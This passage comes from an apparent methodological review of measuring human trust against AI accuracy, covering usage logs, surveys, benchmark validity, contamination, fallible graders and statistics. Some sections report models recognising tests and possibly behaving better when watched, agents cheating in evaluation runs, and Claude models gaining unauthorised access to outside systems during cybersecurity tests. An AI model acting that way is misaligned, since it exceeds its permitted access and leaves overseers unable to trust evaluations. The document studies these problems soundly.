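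The gap exceeded the threshold in 103 of the 144 exchanges, or 72 percent. People are likely to learn to ignore messages sent this often. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the smallest share of exchanges that exceeded it, because the gaps there were smaller.

Timing also created false alarms. In one session, the researcher recorded a flaw before the participant had seen the answer containing it. The machine estimate fell to 0.492 while the human estimate stayed at 0.876, so the system recorded over-trust of 0.384. After the participant read and rated the answer, the human estimate fell to 0.650 and the gap to 0.158.

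The estimate of human trust did not change after 16 of 25 recorded faults. Participants may have missed the faults, or the estimate may have been too crude to detect their doubts. Estimated trust also stayed the same in 21 of the 26 exchanges where the warning to check was the only intervention. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but partly because the system counts a correction as evidence that the model is trustworthy.

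Ding and colleagues present these results as a test of the prototype, not of its effect on users. The study had no comparison group, and the researcher chose when to intervene. The prototype shows that software can update such a gap continuously, but not yet that the gap measures what it is named for.

### What usage logs show

Companies can observe far more people doing real work than any laboratory can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent act without asking. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those who had used it 750 times.

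Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This is plausible, and it shows why approvals alone are a poor measure of oversight. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that some of the change in approvals may come from users adjusting the default settings.

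The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February 2026 report was an exceptionally heavy user. These users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent act alone. Following the same people over time would show how much individuals change.

A high approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights a 93 percent approval rate for agents' permission requests. If 93 percent of the requests were harmless, users could have reached this figure by judging every request correctly or by approving 93 percent at random.

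A rise in approvals has at least three possible causes. In the made-up example below, a user at first approves 80 of an agent's 100 actions and later approves 85.

| | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| Later, if the model is better | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85% |
| Later, if the user is more skilled | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% |
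| Later, if the user is complacent | 72 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 85% |

The approval rate is the same in the last three rows, but the complacent user approves about three times as many bad actions as either of the others. To tell these cases apart, a company needs to know which actions were good. Experts could review a random sample of actions, including ones that users rejected, and calculate what share of the good actions and what share of the bad actions users approved.

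The company should also compare new and experienced users of the same model version on similar tasks, so that it doesn't mistake improvements in the model for improvements in its users. If bad actions are too rare to measure, it could plant harmless ones, with users' consent, and reverse any that they approve. Recording whether users look at a change before approving it would also help. Checking less can be sensible rather than complacent when a model makes fewer errors and the remaining ones are easy to fix.

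Anthropic has one result that covers both users' behaviour and the agent's performance. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The higher success rate makes complacency a less likely explanation for the fall in interventions, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from a better model and how much from more skilful users. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and an average can hide a few people who approved serious mistakes. Software is also unusually easy to test, so the same habits could be riskier in law or medicine.

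### Surveys and audits of the same product

Outsiders rarely have access to such logs, so they often ask people what they do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey in which 49 percent of participants said that made-up answers had not changed their trust in LLMs, 20 percent reported a small loss and 31 percent a large one. Some of the last group seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a made-up answer. Others said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, so a single rating of "trust in ChatGPT" would have averaged over very different uses.

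Surveys also ask whether users check answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure doesn't measure what share of answers users check, since someone who opens one link a month and someone who opens every link could both say yes.

To judge whether people trust a product too much, researchers need both a survey of people's trust and an audit of the product's answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, have done both for news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

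EBU (2025) reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 percent and major inaccuracies 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. The assistants may have been improving. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study to 37 percent in a comparable part of the new one.

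The matching survey, BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), covered 2,000 UK adults in May 2025. Just over a third said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did half of those under 35. The report concludes that many people assume AI summaries are accurate when they are not.

The two sets of figures do not quite establish this. A third is a share of people, so it doesn't show how accurate those people think the summaries are. Someone who trusts AI to be accurate may mean that it usually is, and 80 percent of the audited answers had no major inaccuracy. The survey also asked about AI in general, while the audit found large differences between assistants. Many respondents may never have used an assistant for news. Even in 2026, only 10 percent of people in a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's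 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 64 percent agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38 percent said they would question the information in an AI summary. This suggests that many people think caution is important but don't expect to practise it. Both figures are self-reported, so only a record of behaviour could show how often people check.

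A better-matched study would ask users of each assistant how many of 100 news answers they expect to have a significant problem, as the auditors define it. Journalists would then judge the same version's answers to questions those users ask. If users expected problems in 20 answers and the journalists found them in 45, the signed gap would be +25 points. Comparing assistants would also show whether users of the least reliable one expect more problems than other users do.

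## Testing whether the measure of the model is valid

Errors in the measure of a model's trustworthiness carry over into any comparison with users' trust. Suppose Ruth's chatbot correctly answers 90 percent of the questions in a travel test, but only 75 percent of the questions passengers actually ask. Ruth thinks it is right 80 percent of the time. Using the test score, a researcher would calculate her signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) as −10 points and conclude that she trusts the chatbot too little. Her true gap is +5 points, so encouraging her to trust it more would make her judgement worse.

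### Whether a test measures the right quality

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often test designers establish this. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 445 that introduced a new LLM benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark worked.

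| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality being measured | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures that quality | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks for similar qualities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

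Almost half of the definitions were of contested qualities, such as harmlessness. At least 27 percent of the benchmarks used questions partly because they were easy to obtain, which can bias the results. For example, AIME is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may therefore be a poor measure of how well it handles large numbers.

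These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. A benchmark whose designers offered no evidence of validity may still be valid, but its users can't know that.

Researchers can check a test's validity by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard criteria. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). For example, a researcher could give 20 models a new baggage test, an older baggage test and a poetry test.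 Scores on the two baggage tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with the poetry scores. If all three correlate equally strongly, the new test may measure only general ability. This check can't detect a flaw that both baggage tests share, such as an outdated list of fees.

Another check is to read the answers marked wrong. If the chatbot loses marks for writing "23 kilograms" when the answer key has "23 kg", the test is partly measuring formatting. This risk is common, since 81.3 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches.

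A test can be valid for one claim but not for another. Bean, Kearns and colleagues judged that GSM8K, a widely used problem set, is a generally valid test of school mathematics. They were less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Whether a good score means good results for users

A model can do well on a valid test of knowledge and still be of little help to its users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Participants read a description as if the symptoms were their own, chose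 a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had to consult a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

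The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Stage | Cases in which a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full description | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| Model talks with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from participants leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

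Tests without real users would not have revealed these problems. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases. Across the ten problems, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores, and their choices of response were only weakly related to people's choices.

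The fall from 94.9 to under 34.5 percent probably exaggerates the problem, because any relevant condition counted as a success and a longer list was more likely to include one. The scores for choosing a response don't have this bias. Their difference was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asked better questions might lose less information, but only another trial with people could show whether it does.

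The trial shows that one model can have several accuracy figures. In a study of trust, the fair comparison is between participants' confidence and the suggestions they received, about a third of which were relevant. A researcher who used the 94.9 percent figure instead would probably conclude that participants trusted the models too little, but the participants never saw the answers that figure is based on.

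### Questions a model has already seen

If a model learned from a test's questions and answers during training, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Bean, Kearns and colleagues cite it as a likely reason for rising scores on GSM8K, since models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises the same concern about HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents from METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 34 percent of the tasks have public solutions, which almost certainly appear in the training data of leading models. METR's best-known measure uses only some of the HCAST tasks, and it is unclear how many of those have public solutions.

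A public solution doesn't prove that a model memorised it, but a researcher can work out how much difference memorisation could make. Suppose a model scores 85 percent on a test in which 34 percent of the questions have public answers. In the worst case, it got all of those right from memory. Its accuracy on the rest is then

(0.85 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.77

If the researcher knows which questions have public answers, it is better to score those separately from the rest. A much higher score on the public questions suggests contamination, although they may also be easier. Rewriting them with new airports, fees and dates avoids this problem, because a model that can apply the rules should do about as well on the new versions.

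Test designers can also keep some questions private and put a canary string, a unique piece of meaningless text, in the published files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. These measures don't prevent a subtler form of contamination that Bean, Kearns and colleagues describe, in which developers keep adopting whatever techniques raise scores on a popular benchmark. The models then improve more on the benchmark than on the quality it is meant to measure, even if nobody trains them on the answers.

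### Models that recognise a test

Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported cases of models writing in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test overestimates how well it behaves in ordinary use. This matters less for factual questions than for tests of honesty or cheating, where a model may be able to behave well but not always do so.

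METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR agreed the risk was very low, but thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for such behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

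Researchers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also run the same task in an artificial setting and again with details copied from real use, then compare the results. Or they can tell the model in some runs that the task is a test and in others that it is real. If an agent cheats in 1 percent of runs when told it is in a test and 5 percent when told the work is real, the lower figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. If the two figures are the same, the model may behave consistently, or it may have ignored what it was told.

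A test could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing is real may take actions it would avoid in ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

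### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a researcher watches Ruth's chatbot change 300 bookings and it makes no serious mistake. The true failure rate is not necessarily zero, because a rare failure could easily be absent from 300 runs. If the failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability is 5 percent:

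(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence bound.

| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

The 300 clean runs therefore rule out only rates above 1 percent. If the airline's chatbot changes 10,000 bookings a day, it could still ruin up to 100 of them.

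The calculation is too optimistic if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 different requests, each repeated ten times. If the chatbot always handles the same request the same way, the researcher has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1 to about 10 percent. The real figure is probably in between. Testing several agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so one agent checking another may add little protection.

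The researcher also has to notice every failure. If whoever checks the runs catches only 80 percent of failures, 300 runs with no recorded failures give about as much evidence as 240 runs checked perfectly, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25 percent.

Anthropic's search for the cybersecurity incidents shows that such failures are rare and hard to find. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. A test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have found none. The software that selected the transcripts missed some in which Claude had internet access, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others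 as severe.

### Graders that make mistakes

Researchers often use another LLM to decide whether an answer is right or whether an agent cheated, because nobody has time to read thousands of runs. If they know how often this grader makes mistakes, they can correct the result. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The runs it flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

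flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 10 percent of an agent's runs for cheating, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of cheating is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7 percent. The agent therefore cheated in about 67 of every 1,000 runs. The grader caught 53 of these and also flagged 47 of the 933 clean runs, so nearly half of its flags were false.

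When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity, because most runs are clean and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate when 10% of runs are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 9.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0% |

The formula can even give a negative rate, which means the specificity is wrong or the grader happened to raise fewer false alarms than usual.

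To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, experts have to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs. Checking only the flagged runs would reveal the false alarms but not the failures the grader missed. In the example, the 900 unflagged runs contain about 13 missed failures, so a sample of 100 would include only one or two, too few to estimate sensitivity well. Researchers can plant known failures among the runs to have more cases to test the grader on.

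The Oxford trial of medical advice included a simple check of this kind. Software compared the conditions that participants named with the doctors' lists, allowing for misspellings. Bean, Payne and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand and found that the software had wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two, which left the overall success rate for the sample correct. They had used the same 200 answers to choose the software's settings, so it may have done slightly worse on the others.

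Grading errors can also make users appear worse at spotting a model's mistakes than they are. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and the answer key is wrong for a random 5 percent of questions. A user whose true AUROC (ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones) is 0.71 would score about 0.67.

### Results that go out of date

If a company replaces its chatbot's model with a smaller, cheaper one that is about as accurate, a given level of model confidence may still correspond to a different chance of being correct.

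Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*. They trained each size to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. On the second task, the small, medium and large models were right 89.0, 89.1 and 92.3 percent of the time. Calibration differed substantially between the sizes, but it did not consistently improve or worsen as size increased.

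The models also tended to base their answers on different words. The researchers listed the words they estimated had most influenced each model's answer. They then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of words the lists shared by the number of distinct words across the two lists. If each list has three words and they share one, the overlap is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. Overlap was generally low, even though the models usually gave the same answers.

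Rai and colleagues compared model sizes rather than successive releases, and used classification tasks rather than conversations, so their results don't show how much a chatbot's calibration changes when its maker updates it. On the first task, accuracy also ranged from 85.5 to 91.1 percent, which could explain some of the differences in calibration. But the study shows why similar accuracy is not enough to assume that an old calibration result still holds.

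The practical remedy is to record the exact model version in every study and repeat a fixed set of private questions after each update. A researcher needs about 200 questions per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. Detecting a change in calibration takes more questions, because the researcher has to group the answers by confidence.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

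A conclusion about a model can be right even when the tests behind it are weak. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

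The review was relatively brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove parts, but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

Their doubt about the methods matters because a reassuring result is strong evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time, but a dangerous one passes 80 percent of the time, perhaps because it recognises the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

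(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.042

The test has reduced the estimated risk only from 5 to 4.2 percent. If a dangerous model passed the test only 10 percent of the time, the same result would reduce the estimated risk to about 0.6 percent. How long an estimate stays valid also depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because a model lacks certain abilities, the estimate may not hold for a more capable model, even if its test results look the same.

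METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also reached a mixed conclusion in November, this time with access to extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### When an imperfect measure is good enough

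Every test has some of these faults, but researchers still have to choose models and track their progress. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as rough guides.

This can be reasonable, because a test can get scores wrong and still rank the models correctly. Suppose two agents cheat in 6.7 and 20 percent of runs. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 10 and 20 percent. Because the grader overstates the first agent's rate, the second agent appears to cheat twice as often as the first instead of three times as often, but the ranking is still correct.

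The ranking of two models is reliable only if the grader's error rates are about the same for both. Suppose the grader is more familiar with a third agent's style and so raises fewer false alarms for it, with a specificity of 0.98. If this agent cheats in 8 percent of runs, the grader flags only 8.2 percent of its runs. The agent then looks more honest than the first agent, even though it cheats more. The difference between models must also be larger than the noise in the test. Sadeghi and colleagues cite research in which reordering the answer options changed models' rankings substantially, and removing a tiny fraction of users' votes changed which model came first.

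An imperfect test can also detect change over time, as long as the questions, grader and conditions stay the same. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long the tasks that AI agents can complete take people. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators stands by its core results but thinks many people overstate its precision. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, and a change that large can be clear even when each measurement is rough. Some of METR's tasks have public solutions, and this is a greater concern if newer models have seen more of those solutions than older models have, because contamination would then account for part of the growth.

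Neither ranking nor tracking is enough to establish whether someone trusts a model too much, because the signed gap depends on the model's actual accuracy. Suppose a short course lowers Ruth's confidence in her chatbot from 80 to 75 percent. Her gap goes from −10 to −15 points on the flawed travel test, and from +5 to 0 on the questions passengers really ask. Both measures correctly show a fall of 5 points, but a researcher using the flawed test would conclude that the course had made her judgement worse, even though her confidence now exactly matches the chatbot's accuracy on passengers' questions.

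## Testing whether the comparison with users is valid

Comparing users' trust with a chatbot's accuracy can mislead even if the researcher measures accuracy correctly and the participants answer honestly. Trust and accuracy may be measured in different units, the test questions may be unusually hard or easy, the participants' answers may contain random error, or the participants may differ from the people who will use the chatbot.

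### Putting both sides in the same unit

If Ruth rates her trust in her chatbot at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, her rating is four of the six steps from bottom to top, or 67 percent. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71 percent, which is wrong because the scale starts at 1. Neither figure is the probability that she gives to an answer being right.

Jones and colleagues controlled how often the model was wrong, so their experiments show how inaccurate such conversions can be. In one experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each of five conversations, then rated from 1 to 7 how often the model had said something incorrect.

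| Model's record in the first four conversations | Wrong over all five, by design | Average rating | Rating ÷ 7 | (Rating − 1) ÷ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10% | 3.0 | 43% | 33% |
| Right half the time | 50% | 4.6 | 66% | 60% |
| Always wrong | 90% | 5.6 | 80% | 77% |

On average, participants put the three records in the right order. But both conversions make the best model look much worse than it was and the worst look somewhat better. The ratings alone cannot show whether participants misjudged the models or just avoided the ends of the scale.

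The simplest remedy is to ask users for probabilities. A researcher who already has ratings can convert them by asking a new group of users for both a rating and a probability. Suppose users who choose 3 expect, on average, 50 of 100 answers to be right, and users who choose 6 expect 80. A straight line between these points converts a 5 into 70 percent. The researcher then has to check the line against replies that were not used to fit it, because a 5 may mean 80 percent to novices and 60 percent to experienced users.

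Even a good conversion of ratings to probabilities gives only the average belief of everyone who chose a given rating, such as 5, so it can't show any one person's gap. The researcher must also fit the ratings to users' stated probabilities rather than to the model's accuracy, because fitting them to accuracy would make the average gap zero whatever users believed.

Comparing only rankings needs no conversion, but it cannot show whether users trust a model too much. If every user became 20 points more confident in every model, the ranking would stay the same.

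### How the choice of questions can decide the result

Expressing both trust and accuracy as probabilities puts them in the same units, but harder or easier questions can change the gap between them just as a less or more accurate model can. If a user always gives the model a 0.8 chance of being right, the signed gap (trust minus accuracy) is +0.25 on questions the model gets right 55 percent of the time and −0.15 on questions it gets right 95 percent of the time.

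The lower figure is realistic. On the questions that Steyvers and colleagues showed to participants, GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time and PaLM2 was right 50 percent of the time. They spread the questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which gave participants many doubtful answers to notice, but the average gap applies only to that mix of questions.

If the researcher knows how common each kind of question is in ordinary use, reweighting the results can help. In this made-up example, half the test questions are hard, compared with a tenth of the questions people really ask:

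| | Human confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 75% | 40% | +35 |
| Easy questions | 85% | 90% | −5 |
| Test, half hard | 80% | 65% | +15 |
| Ordinary use, one-tenth hard | 84% | 85% | −1 |

Users' average confidence is almost exactly right in ordinary use, although the test suggests that they are far too trusting. They are still badly overconfident on hard questions, but the average doesn't show this. Reweighting assumes that people judge an answer the same way in both settings, but someone who has just seen several wrong answers may become more suspicious of the next one.

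Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the choice of questions makes people look overconfident. Many experiments found that people were overconfident about general knowledge, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people. Critics replied that the researchers had picked unusually misleading questions, and found less overconfidence with questions that represented a subject fairly. Others objected that those questions were merely easier. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed the evidence and concluded that difficulty alone did not explain the difference in overconfidence. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a fair sample is a random selection of the questions its users ask.

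### How random error imitates misjudgement

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same replies could make people look either overconfident or underconfident, depending on the method of analysis. They reproduced both results with a model in which people report their true judgements with some random error.

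For example, suppose a user knows exactly how likely each of a chatbot's answers is to be right, but is careless when reporting this on a slider. A third of the user's ratings are 20 points too low, a third are correct and a third are 20 points too high, though none can go below 0 or above 100 percent. There are five levels of probability, with the same number of answers at each.

| True probability that the answer is right | Replies, each equally common | Average reply |
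|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70%, 90%, 100% | 87% |
| 70% | 50%, 70%, 90% | 70% |
| 50% | 30%, 50%, 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 10%, 30%, 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 0%, 10%, 30% | 13% |

If the researcher sorts the answers by their true probability of being right, the user looks slightly underconfident about the best ones, giving them 87 percent on average instead of 90. If the researcher sorts them by the user's reply, the user looks overconfident. When the user says 90 or 100 percent, the average reply is 93 percent but only 83 percent of the answers are right, because they include some with a true probability of 70 percent that happened to get a high reply.

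The signed gap over all the answers is zero, as it should be, but the ECE is 0.04 even though the user's judgement is perfect. Error of this size is realistic, since its variance is 0.027 before the ends of the scale cut it off, and Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* cites estimates of 0.015 to 0.03 from earlier experiments.

Asking users to rate each answer twice helps to separate error in their ratings from real overconfidence. The researcher groups the answers by their first rating, then compares each group's average second rating with its accuracy. In the example, answers first rated at 90 or 100 percent would average 81 percent the second time, close to their accuracy of 83 percent. This works only if the errors in the two ratings are independent, so the researcher should leave enough time for users to forget their first rating.

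Chance variation in measured accuracy can also make users' trust look miscalibrated. An example from Juslin and colleagues can be adapted to chatbots. Suppose four groups of users each have 75 percent confidence in a different model, and each model's true accuracy is 75 percent. In a short test, the models score 80, 70, 80 and 70 percent by chance. The signed gaps are then −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, so users seem to trust the lower-scoring models too much, although all four models are equally accurate.

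This is one reason for the hard-easy effect, in which people look more overconfident on harder tests. Merkle writes the relationship between accuracy and the gap as

covariance(accuracy, gap) = covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy)

The result is always negative when average confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test, as it nearly always does. Even someone who gives exactly the right probability for every question will show the effect, because luck affects their accuracy but not their confidence. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for this and for the limits of the confidence scale, the effect almost disappeared from the data of earlier studies that used two-option general knowledge questions.

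A finding that users are more overconfident when a model does badly is therefore weak evidence of a psychological bias. The effect that Michael and colleagues found in LLMs is harder to dismiss because they compared the models' confidence with probabilities from life tables rather than with results from a short test.

### How reliable a difference is

A researcher may want to know which users have the largest gaps, perhaps to offer them training. This requires a reliable score for each person. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from measurement error. When two scores vary equally, the reliability of the difference between them is

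reliability of difference = (average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation)

Suppose 100 people each use a different assistant, and the researcher measures each person's confidence and each assistant's accuracy, both with a reliability of 0.8. People with better assistants tend to be more confident, so the two scores correlate at 0.5. The reliability of the gap between confidence and accuracy is then (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so 40 percent of the variation in the gap is measurement error.

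| Reliability of each score | Correlation between them | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

Subtracting one score from the other removes what they have in common but keeps the errors in both. The more closely users' confidence follows their assistants' accuracy, the less the gap between the two really varies from user to user, and the larger the share of the measured variation that comes from error.

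Measuring the gap unreliably also makes its correlations with other variables look weaker. If the gap's true correlation with costly mistakes is 0.40 and the gap is measured with a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be only about 0.31, even if the researcher counts the mistakes perfectly. Doubling the number of answers each person judges would raise the reliability to 0.75.

The problem is smaller when all participants judge the same answers. Accuracy is then the same for everyone, so subtracting it adds no error to comparisons between participants. The problem also affects group averages much less, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

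### Who takes part

Even a reliably measured gap between trust and trustworthiness may apply only to the people in the study. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that crowd workers give only a general picture of how people make decisions with AI, and many other participants are students. Jones and colleagues recruited psychology undergraduates, and the conversations in their first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

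The direction of this bias is hard to predict, because low stakes may make people less careful than they are at home, while warnings and repeated questions about their confidence may make them more careful. Researchers could find out by repeating part of a cheap study with a smaller group who use the model for their own work over several weeks.

Participants also affect how trustworthy the model is in a study, because a model may work better for some people than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people ask a customer service agent built on GPT-4o to change or return orders. In the US, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second figure comes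 from only 22 people.

If everyone expected the agent to succeed half the time, speakers of Standard American English would be almost exactly right, and speakers of African American Vernacular English would be overconfident by about 11 percentage points. Using a single accuracy figure for everyone would hide this difference.

### Simulated participants

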